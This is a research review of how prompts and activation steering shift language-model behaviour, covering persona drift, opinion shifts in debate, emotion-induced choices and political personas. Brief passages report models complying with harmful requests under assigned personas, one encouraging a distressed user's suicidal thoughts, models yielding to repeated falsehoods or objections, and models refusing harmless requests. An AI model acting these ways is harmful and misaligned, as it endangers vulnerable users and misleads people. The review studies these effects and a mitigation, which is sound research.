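A test of a steering effect, such as the effect of "generous" on gifts, needs at least five things:

1. Several phrasings, which someone should write before seeing any results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) offers a good model. Its researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite 285 prompts without answering them, kept the 262 acceptable rewrites, ran each four times and reported the change with a confidence interval. A full test would also convey the disposition through another cue, such as examples in character.
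2. Several positions: the system prompt, the first user turn and the turn just before the question. One version should include a contrary sentence from the user. Whether the effect lasts over many turns needs a test of its own.
3. A neutral preface of equal length, such as "You are a punctual decision maker". The effect of "generous" is the difference from this version, because almost any added text may shift the answer. Liu and colleagues matched their harmless documents to the harmful ones to within two words.
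4. Several models, with separate results for each. Models differ greatly in how easily a prompt steers them, and some may not manage the task at all. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), persona prompts reliably moved the models that passed an attention check on a moral questionnaire and couldn't move the ones that failed it.
5. Repeated sampling, spread across the phrasings.

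Spreading the samples matters because repeating one phrasing can't average out the peculiarities of that phrasing. Suppose the true effects of different phrasings typically vary by w points around their average, and single answers to the same prompt vary by s points. With W phrasings and N answers in total, the typical error in the estimated average is

error = √(w²/W + s²/N)

Suppose results vary between phrasings with a standard deviation (w) of 8 points, and answers to the same phrasing vary with a standard deviation (s) of 20 points. Then 400 answers to one phrasing give an error of about 8 points, while 400 answers split evenly across eight phrasings give an error of 3 points. Collecting 10,000 answers to the single phrasing would still leave the error at about 8 points.

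The results should include the smallest and largest shifts as well as the average. If "generous" adds 15 points in one phrasing and subtracts 5 in another, the average is a gain of 5, which matches neither result. A developer who has to choose one phrasing needs to see the range.

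## What happens to the effect in a long conversation?

In a long conversation, a persona assigned at the start can fade, or a new one can build up without anyone assigning it. For example, a model whose system prompt calls it selfish might be splitting money evenly by the fortieth turn. A model with no such prompt might turn stingy after reading about charity fraud for an hour. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, with different models and measurements, so it takes some work to tell when to expect each.

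### Characters over a hundred rounds

The most thorough test of fading is *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), which had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. It put the character in the system prompt and then ran two kinds of conversation, each more than 100 rounds long. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character about such things as a favourite book. In goal-oriented ones, the user wanted ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. Both kinds had more rounds than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats.

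The researchers reused saved conversations because holding a fresh one for every test question would have cost too much. They cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and added the same test questions at each point. Any change in the answer to a question therefore comes from the history before it.

The models kept to their characters less as both kinds of conversation went on, especially when the user wanted ordinary help. A judge model scored every reply for the character's knowledge, style and staying in character, and all three scores fell. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire also moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same models gave without a character. Even the longest conversation, at 110,000 tokens, took up less than half of that model's context limit, so the models hadn't run out of context.

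So the models went back to their default behaviour rather than just becoming erratic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also checked this by looking for words and phrases that distinguished a model playing a character from the same model without one. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Magnificent" as Gaston and "As an AI" as itself. By the end of the conversations, the number of these distinguishing words and phrases had fallen by 41%.

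When a villain persona fades, the change looks like an improvement. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about the most painful way to kill someone, but flatly refused after 102 rounds. However, after long interviews the models also refused harmless questions more often. One refused to explain how to stage a massacre for a television show, which it had done at the start. For a tutor told to teach by asking questions, fading is a loss, because the model's default is to give the answer. The student still gets correct information and may not notice that the tutor has stopped teaching through questions.

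Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. The user in these experiments asked a fixed list of questions and never reacted to the answers. A real user would probably complain when the model slipped out of character, and the complaint would serve as a reminder of the role.

All seven models date from 2025. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests newer models, which also keep to a persona less well in a multi-turn chat than in a one-off survey. The other party in those chats nudges the model towards choices that don't suit the persona, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of pressure. Across all its tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of those that tested one trait and 80.6% of those that tested three together. The lighter GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of the one-trait tasks but only 45.7% of the three-trait ones. A persona with several traits is evidently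 still hard for a small model even before the conversation gets long.

### Why an instruction loses ground

The usual explanation is attention decay. A language model computes each token from a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. The weights add up to one, so an instruction's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If every token had the same weight, a 30-token instruction would get 10% of the weight in a context of 300 tokens and 0.05% in a context of 60,000. Real models don't weight all tokens equally, which is presumably why a persona can last for dozens of rounds.

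This idea goes back at least to *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), an early benchmark in which one copy of a model talked to another. LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that sycophancy may worsen drift. A model that has learned to please people will have trouble staying rude, so personas that depart from socially expected behaviour may fade sooner.

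Attention decay depends only on the amount of text. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that requests for help weakened the characters more than interviews did, even after they adjusted for the number of tokens, so the content of the turns must matter too. In an interview, each reply in character becomes another example of the character. When a model playing a vampire gives a shortbread recipe, the reply shows little of the character, and the model later treats it as something an ordinary assistant would write.

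This explanation is incomplete, though, because the interviews weakened the characters. If it were complete, they should have strengthened them, as further examples do in Bigelow and colleagues' belief formula. On questions about the character's background and expertise, the answers even got worse by about the same amount in both kinds of conversation. The instruction seems to lose influence whatever the user talks about, and replies in character make up for only part of the loss.

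A formula from *DIAL* (2026) is useful for putting a number on this loss. The method runs a model on the same request with and without an instruction and mixes the two sets of predictions. For a choice between two possible next tokens, the mixture is

log-odds = (1 − α) × log-odds without the instruction + α × log-odds with it

The number α is the adherence level. At 1 the model behaves as it would with an ordinary prompt, at 0 the instruction has no effect, and above 1 the instruction has more effect than the prompt alone would give it. (Much above 2, the text starts to lose coherence.)

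*DIAL* uses α to set how closely a model follows an instruction, but the same scale can describe a persona that is fading. In an invented example, a selfish answer has log-odds of −3 by default (α = 0) and +3 just after an instruction to be selfish (α = 1), when its probability is 95%. When α has fallen to a half, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. At a quarter, the log-odds are −1.5 and the probability is 18%, a smaller drop than in the first halving.

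*DIAL* also trains a small add-on network to produce these mixtures more efficiently. The network adjusts the model's activations at every token, so its influence shouldn't weaken as the conversation gets longer, unlike that of a sentence in the system prompt. But this is activation steering, which someone who can only type into the conversation can't use.

### Questionnaires and transcripts disagree

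Whether a persona appears to have faded can depend on how the researcher checks. The researcher can stop the conversation and give the model a questionnaire, or have an observer read the conversation and rate what the model said.

*Stable Personas* (2026) used both on models playing people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The scores below are averages on an ADHD index, and the ranges cover three ways of writing the persona.

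| Persona | Model's own questionnaire | Observers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low symptoms | 0.9–1.8 | 0.0–0.9 |
| Moderate symptoms | 15.1–21.1 | 13.4–17.6 |
| High symptoms | 28.2–30.1 | 19.4–20.7 |

With no persona, the models reported nearly as many symptoms as with one version of the moderate persona, but observers saw almost none. This is probably because the questionnaire lists every symptom and requires an answer, while observers can rate only what comes up in the conversation. With a persona, the description also stays in the model's context, so the model's questionnaire answers could still match the persona long after it had disappeared from ordinary replies.

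The two measures of a persona's strength can move in opposite directions. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), four of the five models reported more severe symptoms on the questionnaire as the conversation went on. GPT-5.4 was one of those four, but observers rated each successive stretch of its transcripts as less severe. Both measures rose for Gemini and DeepSeek, and both fell for GPT OSS.

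It isn't clear why GPT-5.4 differs. Perhaps a model that has described several skipped meals has more to report on a form, while the conversation has moved on to other things. Neither measure can replace testing the choice a researcher cares about, so someone who wants to know whether "selfish" still affects gifts at turn 40 should run the money task at turn 40.

### Counting a change of mind

Unintended steering is harder to measure because no instruction specifies how the model should change, so Geng and colleagues asked the same question before and after the context filled up. One question was whether the director of an intensive care unit should move a ventilator to a new patient to save more lives. They counted a shift if the model switched between supporting and opposing this.

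The 54.7% for GPT-5 is therefore the share of questions on which it changed sides after ten rounds of debate. To measure how far its opinions moved, the researchers had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original position.

Models also tend to disagree on the questions used. Half were moral dilemmas, and half were requests that one model would accept and another would refuse as unsafe. Claude 4 Sonnet often refused, which tended to persuade its opponent that the request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's shift may therefore have been towards caution, and never changing its answer in a debate would be no better.

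A count of changed answers includes changes caused by indecision. If a model picks its preferred side 90% of the time, at random, two of its answers to the same question will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even with nothing in between. Four of the six models that read political texts shifted less than that. The reading result is more convincing because stated positions consistently moved towards the politics of the text, which random answers wouldn't do. Grok 4's shift of 27.2% is also well above 18%.

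The models' actions changed as well as their statements. Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. For example, a model that had been asked about banning single-use plastics might have to choose which utensils to order. After the reading, Grok 4 changed 23.3% of its actions, a little less than its statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 25.6% of its actions but only 13.0% of its statements, so monitoring only its statements would have missed about half of the change. These totals don't show whether a model changed its statement and its action on the same question.

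Under one-sided persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their statements within the first few rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. When models read book extracts, the effect of length depended on the book. Longer extracts from conservative books produced more shifts, up to the maximum of 80,000 tokens. Progressive books changed an answer early or not at all, probably because the models already leaned progressive and could shift less in that direction.

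The effect may not depend on the text's specific arguments. In a follow-up with a few of the texts and ten survey questions, Grok 4 changed sides 90% of the time after conservative reading, and did so just as often when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most similar in wording to the question. After progressive reading, blanking out those sentences lowered its rate from 70% to 53%. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no consistent pattern. If a book's general outlook is enough, the model may be inferring what sort of person holds that outlook and answering accordingly. But each figure is based on only a few dozen answers, and similarity of wording is a crude way to find the sentences that make an argument.

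Geng and colleagues asked their second question immediately after the reading or debate. It is unknown whether the new position would last through an hour of unrelated work.

### Therapy, philosophy and code

A model with no assigned persona can also drift away from its usual character as an assistant. Lu and colleagues tracked this drift along the Assistant Axis, a direction in the models' internal activations that they had found by having three open models play 275 roles. They gave the tested models no system prompt and had other models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns.

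In coding and writing conversations, the models stayed close to their usual position on the axis. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved a long way towards the end associated with characters such as ghosts and bards. This happened with all three models tested, regardless of which of three models played the user.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience took it out of that role. A conversation about feelings may therefore look like drift mainly because the user's messages become steadily more intimate, rather than because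 the effect accumulates. If so, a coding question should bring the model most of the way back to its usual role.

The finding about code may not hold for much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) interrupted long coding sessions with 23 models and asked them to set the task aside and answer questions about themselves. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how much each answer still sounded like an assistant. The main measure used five questions about the model as a coder. With a wider set of 25 questions, the drift away from sounding like an assistant was smaller in 22 of the 23 models but followed the same pattern. Both results could be right, because Lu and colleagues examined the coding replies themselves, and a model might go on writing code normally while the way it describes itself changes.

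Leaving the usual role makes harm more likely, though it isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an innocent question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of role also mattered. The model complied more as a "demon" than as an "angel", though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

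### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy was to stop the activations from moving too far from the Assistant. At a given layer, activation capping replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activations lie along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 10 and the activations reach only 7, the formula adds 3 in the Assistant's direction. If they reach 12, it changes nothing. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum, so it doesn't intervene while the model behaves normally, whereas ordinary activation steering is applied all the time.

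The researchers set τ near the Assistant's typical position and applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without the cap, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60% and didn't lower scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

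A cut of 60% from such a high rate still leaves many harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also tested many combinations of layers and thresholds on the same kind of prompt and picked the best, so the figure may slightly overstate the benefit. More importantly for long conversations, these prompts assign a persona at once, and the evidence that capping stops gradual drift comes from individual cases. In one, Llama gradually slipped out of its role while talking with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The cap prevented the worst of this.

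Capping would presumably also limit personas that a developer wants. The method can't distinguish a vampire persona intended for a game from one that emerged by accident, since both are far from the Assistant persona.

### Fifty repetitions of a falsehood

To test whether a persistent user can talk a model into affirming false statements, a University of Arizona team took 100 of them, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each up to 50 times in a conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the seven models affirmed the falsehood in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest model, had the highest rate. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu* gives rates of 3.1% or less for the other six.

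Even GPT-3.5 moved less than the models in the debates did. It accepted 4 of the 100 statements at first and 18 after 50 repetitions, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* reports that in 34 of the 100 conversations, the model switched between rejecting and accepting the same statement rather than settling on a new belief.

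Arguing had a different effect from repeating. These are the shares of responses that affirmed the falsehood:

| Model | Repetition | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.08% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0% | 22.2% |

DeepSeek-R1's high figure is uncertain because it was often sarcastic, and the researchers had trouble classifying some of its replies.

There are two good reasons to expect repetition to do so little. First, the model starts out nearly certain that the claim is false, so a push that would change its answer to an evenly balanced moral dilemma has little effect on its answer here. The Arizona team's results fit this, since the models accepted more falsehoods on obscure subjects, where they were probably less certain. Second, the model replies each time, so after 20 repetitions the context holds up to 20 rejections by the assistant as well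 as the user's 20 statements of the falsehood. Simhi and colleagues' work on persistence suggests that those rejections make the next one more likely.

In a less reassuring report by UNESCO and University College London, researchers objected to correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), all 15 models abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then ran 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three models gave way. A model that gives in at once is probably deferring to the user, which is a failure but has little to do with the length of the conversation.

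### When does a conversation erode a persona, and when does it create one?

The earlier invented example shows how the same process can produce both results. A selfish answer again has log-odds of −3 by default and +3 just after the instruction. Suppose that the instruction's adherence level halves every 20 turns, and that every 20 turns of selfish talk add 1 to the log-odds.

| Turns | Instruction, then recipes | Instruction, then selfish talk | No instruction, selfish talk |
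|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 50% | 73% | 12% |
| 40 | 18% | 62% | 27% |
| 60 | 10% | 68% | 50% |

If the conversation is only about recipes, the persona disappears. If it is selfish talk, the persona weakens at first, because the instruction fades faster than the evidence grows, and then recovers. Without any instruction, the same talk slowly creates the persona. By turn 60, the two models that have had selfish conversations are closer to each other than the two that started with the same instruction. The numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because real evidence would probably grow more slowly as it accumulated, and old turns would fade too.

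A conversation should therefore erode a persona when the instruction appears only once, the persona is far from the model's default, and the user's requests give the model no occasion to show it. The goal-oriented conversations with Lestat met all three conditions. A conversation should create a persona when many turns push in the same direction and the model had no firm position to start with. This applies to debates about moral dilemmas but not to settled facts such as the shape of a square. Emotional conversations differ from both cases because the latest message alone can move a model much of the way out of its usual role.

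An instruction that stays in force helps a model keep a persona. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), AI agents reliably kept a persona while the system-level text supported it. Once the researchers removed that support, the conversation so far could sustain the persona or undermine it. Some agents resumed normal conversation without resuming their old identity, so normal-sounding conversation doesn't prove that the persona has returned.

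If no person takes part in a conversation, there may be little to keep a model in any particular character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that a model talking to another model settles into whichever mode its training reinforced most. The assigned persona would then fade as one that nobody had requested built up.

This leads to predictions for the money task that are easy to test. After the word "selfish", forty turns of recipes should bring Llama-3.1-8B's average gift back up towards its default, while forty turns of defending greed should keep it low, even if someone deletes the word from the system prompt. After "generous", the recipes should make almost no difference, because that word had barely changed the gift.

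## When does a steered model react more strongly than people do?

Fear makes people more cautious with money, and a language model told to act afraid also becomes more cautious. To compare the two effects, a researcher needs the average choices of people and of the model, each with and without the fear. Dividing the model's shift by the human shift gives a ratio, which is above 1 when the model reacts more strongly.

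Suppose fear lowers the share of gambles that people accept from 50% to 40%. A model could respond in several ways:

| Model's share of gambles | Ratio to the human shift | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 4 | Overshoot |
| 50% to 40% | 1 | Match |
| 50% to 47% | 0.3 | Undershoot |
| 50% to 60% | −1 | Wrong direction |

The ratio is useless when people barely shift, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. It also measures shifts rather than levels, so a model can overshoot and still end up closer to people than it began. Few studies measure all four averages. Many test only the model and take the direction of the human shift from published experiments. This is enough to show that a model shifted in the wrong direction, but it can confirm an overshoot only if the overshoot is extreme.

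### A sure sum or a gamble

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested how emotions change models' choices in a dozen tasks that psychologists had already tried on people. They induced each emotion in two ways, by prompting and by activation steering. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a human feeling, say, fear, and set the strength with a word such as "mild" or "highly". The steering used a vector built from emotional and neutral texts. Most of their results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can reason before it answers.

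In the first task, the model chose between a sure sum S and a gamble that paid G with probability p and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value is pG, so its advantage over the sure sum is ΔEV = pG − S. The researchers described the model's choices with this rule:

P(gamble) = σ(τ × ΔEV + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, τ is how sharply the model responds to ΔEV, and b is the model's general leaning towards or away from gambling. A gamble has to offer −b/τ in extra expected value for the model to choose it half the time.

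Take a 55% chance of $40 against a certain $20. The gamble is worth $22 on average, so ΔEV is $2. If τ is 1.5 and b is 0, the chance of gambling is σ(3), or 95%. Fear could lower b, or it could also flatten the response to the odds, and the results look very different. The values of τ and b in this table are invented:

| Player | 45% chance of $40 or a sure $20 | 55% chance of $40 or a sure $20 | 55% chance of $200 or a sure $100 |
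|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (τ = 1.5, b = 0) | 5% | 95% | over 99% |
| Cautious (τ = 1.5, b = −4) | under 1% | 27% | over 99% |
| Refuses to gamble (τ = 0.05, b = −5) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The cautious player usually passes up a $2 advantage but takes a $10 one. The third player no longer responds to the odds.

With no emotion prompt, Qwen3-4B behaved like the calm player and switched to the gamble almost exactly where the expected values crossed. With the fear prompt, it behaved like the third player and almost never gambled at any odds tested. The anger prompt made it gamble even when the odds were against it. People also generally take fewer risks when afraid and more when angry, though the size of the effect varies between tasks.

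Milder wording didn't reliably weaken the reaction. Even "mild" fear could reduce gambling to almost zero, so a researcher who wants to simulate a slightly nervous investor may not find a prompt that works. Activation steering was easier to adjust. As its strength increased, the model gradually became more cautious but still gambled more often at better odds. At very high strengths, activation steering too made the model less sensitive to the odds. Its effects were also generally smaller than those of the prompts, and less reliable across tasks and models.

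It is less certain that the fear prompt made Qwen3-4B react more strongly than a person would. Tak and colleagues ran no human participants, so the model's shift can't be compared with a human one. Their gambles also ranged only from about 15% worse than the sure sum to about 15% better. Someone who would settle for $37 instead of a 50% chance of $100 is cautious but hardly bizarre, and if they valued all gains by the same power rule, they would turn down every gamble in this set. So although Qwen3-4B's refusals were a drastic change for the model, they wouldn't be extraordinary in a person.

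A second measurement is more telling. The researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to a stated probability p, using a standard formula:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p. If β rises to 3 while α stays at 1, a 70% chance counts for only 34%. Qwen3-4B's probability weights were nearly accurate when no emotion was induced. Under the fear prompt, even high probabilities counted for little, while activation steering distorted the weights more mildly.

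### Refusing every coin flip

The best evidence of overshoot comes from a task in which the model could accept or reject a coin flip that would win it G dollars or lose it L dollars, each between $5 and $14. Psychologists describe such choices with a number λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. In the simplest version, a player accepts when G is greater than λL.

People usually weigh losses more heavily than gains, and fear can increase the difference. Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B weighed the two about equally, so its λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, was about 1. Activation steering towards fear gradually raised λ to about 1.5, which means the model weighed an $8 loss about as heavily as a $12 gain.

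With the fear prompt, the model rejected every coin flip, even one that would win $14 or lose $5, for an average gain of $4.50. This made λ impossible to estimate, because an estimate requires both acceptances and rejections. If the model was weighing gains against losses at all, its λ was above 14/5, or 2.8, but values of 3 and 300 fit the data equally well. A standardised effect size can't solve this problem, and it deserves the same caution as the enormous ones in the Putin study. Tak and colleagues warn that a larger effect isn't more human once the choices have reached the end of the scale.

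The refusals may have looked more unanimous because the models always produced the most likely next token, so a modest preference for the safe option could appear as the same choice every time. But activation steering still gave graded results under the same setting, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Other emotions, other directions

Fear and gambling are the clearest case, and several others came out differently. This table shows the direction of the effect in published human studies and in Qwen3-4B:

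| Emotion and choice | People | Model with a prompt | Model with activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, avoiding unknown odds | Less | Slightly more | Less |
| Sadness, giving money to a stranger | More | More | More |
| Anger, support for welfare payments | Less | No clear change | More |
| Anger, relying on stereotypes | More | No clear change | No clear change |

In the test with unknown odds, the model chose between two urns. One held 25 winning balls and 25 losing ones, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most of the models avoided the unknown urn nearly every time even when no emotion was induced, which is far more often than people do. Sadness makes people avoid the unknown urn less, but the sadness prompt made Qwen3-4B avoid it slightly more, moving the model even further from human behavior. Activation steering made the model avoid it less, as sadness does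 in people, particularly when the prize was large.

The models matched people more closely in the dictator game. Sad people give more to a stranger, and so did Qwen3-4B with either method and the other models that wrote out their thinking. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the models didn't write out their thinking. Sadness and disgust also led most models to reject unfair offers more often in the ultimatum game, as they do in people. Tak and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this result from descriptions of the game, which researchers have studied for decades. The same doubt applies to GPT-4o's apparent cognitive dissonance.

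On welfare, activation steering towards anger moved Qwen3-4B's answers in the wrong direction rather than too far. Angry people want to spend less on welfare recipients, but the steered model's answers favoured spending more. One possible reason is that the vector mixed anger at a person with outrage at injustice, and only the first would make someone less generous to a recipient.

Sadness lowers the price at which people will sell an everyday object they own, such as a plain mug, and raises the price they will pay for one. Neither prompting nor activation steering reproduced both effects in Qwen3-4B. With no emotion, the model would on average sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. The sadness prompt lowered the selling price to $4.45, as in people, but it also lowered the buying price to $7.44. Activation steering raised the buying price to $9.95 and left the selling price almost unchanged.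 These shifts are hard to interpret because the model's buying price was higher than its selling price even with no emotion, whereas people normally ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it.

### Thinking about an emotion

Reasoning made the models more rational and, in many tasks, easier to steer with emotion. Models that reasoned followed expected value closely until someone added an emotion, which then guided their choices. When the models didn't reason, their choices often hardly depended on the odds, and an emotion changed their tone more reliably than their decisions.

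The models' written thinking suggests why the prompts had such strong effects. In one example, Qwen3-8B, the larger model, had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. With no emotion induced, it answered that it was indifferent. Given the fear prompt, it first wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be frightened, then reasoned that a scared person would want security, and took the $100. Steering the activations instead made the thinking itself agitated and repetitive, with remarks about shaking.

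The prompt therefore has the model answer a psychology question about what a frightened person would do. The textbook answer is to avoid risk, and a model that applies this answer to every gamble will never take one. A frightened person also has other motives, such as wanting the money, and these can outweigh the fear when the bet is good enough. Tak and colleagues draw a similar distinction between theorising about how an emotion should affect a choice and having the emotion change how the choice is made.

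A steered model can reject an option that even the most timid person would have no reason to reject. Qwen3-4B compared an action that would certainly save one life with one that had a 25% chance of saving five and a 75% chance of saving three. The second saves more lives either way. With the fear prompt, the model calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, went back and forth about whether the user wanted the answer to reflect fear, and chose to save one. With the anger prompt, it chose the second option. Qwen3-8B, also under an anger prompt, answered that it was indifferent between $20 and $30.

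These are single examples, and a model's written thinking doesn't always match its answer. When Qwen3-8B chose between $20 and $30 with no emotion induced, its thinking reached the answer "indifferent", but it then picked the $30. Steering only the thinking is a better test. When Tak and colleagues did this with their emotion vectors, choices in several tasks shifted about as much as when they steered the final answer too. This suggests that much of the effect of activation steering comes through the thinking, but they didn't run an equivalent test for prompts.

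### Large shifts that have nothing to do with emotion

A steered model may also change its choices a lot without changing them the way people do. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the change separately from its direction. They steered the activations of 23 small models towards six emotions and had them play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Their first score is the average size of the change in a model's answer, as a share of the largest possible change. The second counts a change as positive if it goes the way human studies predict and as negative if it goes the other way.

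If an emotion flips four of ten yes-or-no choices, three in the direction people shift and one in the opposite direction, the first score is 0.4 and the second is 0.2. If two flip in each direction, the first score is still 0.4, but the second is zero.

When it reasoned before answering, the smallest Llama 3.2 model scored 0.393 for the size of its changes and 0.063 for how well their direction matched people's. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.246 for size and zero for direction. Lin and colleagues also steered the models with random vectors that represented no emotion, and these moved the choices about as far, scoring 0.401 for the Llama model and 0.252 for Gemma. Emotion vectors usually did better on direction, but most of the movement seems to have come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector represented.

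Reasoning made the changes larger here too, in 18 of the 23 models. These results don't carry over directly to prompts, but they are another reason to compare an emotional prompt with a neutral one.

### When nobody names the emotion

The prompts that overshot told the model which emotion to show. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write a short scene that would cause an emotion such as anger, without naming it, and then put the scene into the conversation as the model's own statement. The models' ratings of the feeling in such scenes mostly matched the intended emotions. Two of the six models confused anger with sadness, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment.

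The other four played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks 100 times. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their heavy penalties make the player lose money in the long run. The other two pay $50 a card and make a profit overall. The score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. In an earlier study, people in a happy mood found the good decks sooner, while sad people improved more gradually.

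On average, the scenes made no significant difference to the models' scores, so at most this shows the models reacting less strongly than people do. But each condition had only 18 runs, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Anger had some narrower effects, but they depended on the model and the program around it. In one set-up, Qwen2.5-7B settled on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier when steered toward anger, whereas GPT-oss-20b settled later. In another, anger made GPT-oss-20b slower to abandon the bad decks after a poor start. None of these effects reliably led to worse decisions later.

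Naming the emotion may cause the overshoot, but neither experiment compared a named emotion with an unnamed one, and the two used different tasks and mostly different models. The explanation is plausible. It would fit the written thinking, because a model that reads a sad or angry scene has no instruction to display anything. It would also be roughly the reverse of what happens in people, whose moods influence their judgement more when they don't notice where the mood comes from. A researcher could test it by putting the scenes that don't name an emotion before the coin flips.

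### Political personas and the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Many participants also gave details such as their age, income and politics, so their answers can be compared directly with those of models given similar personas. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) put 10,000 of these dilemmas to three models, using 14 personas in opposite pairs, such as "You are a conservative person" and "You are a progressive person".

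The answers yield nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old, humans over pets, or people of high social status over people of low status. Each preference is a number from −1 to 1. If a player spares the young character 75% of the time and the old one 25%, the preference is 0.5, and a negative number means the player favours the old. To compare two opposite personas, Kim and colleagues took the difference between them on each preference and combined the nine differences:

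distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₉²)

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. That could mean they differed by 0.16 on each of the nine preferences, or by 0.48 on just one. Social status stood out. The conservative persona favoured people of high status, and the progressive persona favoured people of low status, which reversed the model's default.

Conservative and progressive people, by contrast, gave much the same answers. People's answers differed more by age and gender than by politics, and no group of people in the study reversed any of the nine preferences. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also gave sharply different answers under different political personas. Their answers differed more than GPT-4o's between the other pairs of personas too, with Llama 2 showing the largest differences on average, and their preferences reversed more often.

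A second measure shows whether a persona made the model more like the people it was imitating. It is the same kind of distance, but between the model and those people, so lower is better. The last two rows show how often the model gave a usable answer.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona, compared with everyone | 0.852 | 1.015 | 1.225 |
| Conservative persona, compared with conservatives | 0.901 | 1.077 | 1.174 |
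| Progressive persona, compared with progressives | 1.160 | 0.994 | 1.259 |
| Usable answers as a conservative | 97.4% | 99.8% | 7.2% |
| Usable answers as a progressive | 92.5% | 97.0% | 36.2% |

With a progressive persona, GPT-4o was considerably further from real progressives than it was from people in general when it had no persona. GPT-3.5 changed little on this measure, so its two personas moved apart without either getting much closer to its human counterpart. Llama 2's figures mean little, because it refused or dodged 93% of the dilemmas as a conservative, and the few it answered may not be typical.

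This is overshoot in a slightly different sense, because the study compared two existing groups of people with two versions of one model, rather than making people more conservative. The model exaggerates the difference between the groups. Part of the gap could come from the wording. Participants placed their politics on a sliding scale and many chose the middle, while a model given only the description "a conservative person" may respond as someone more committed. The study also used a single prompt for each persona, and all three models are now old.

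Personas can have a milder effect on other moral questions. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) compared six kinds of persona on everyday moral disputes. Political ideology and personality again had the strongest influence, but the personas mostly changed how much blame a model assigned, not whom it blamed.

### Telling a model to behave like a student

Even if a persona can exaggerate human differences, describing the actual participants in an experiment might still help. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player freely picks one of six potions and then guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. A surprise test on all the recipes follows. The researchers had data from 175 people and ran each model 50 times.

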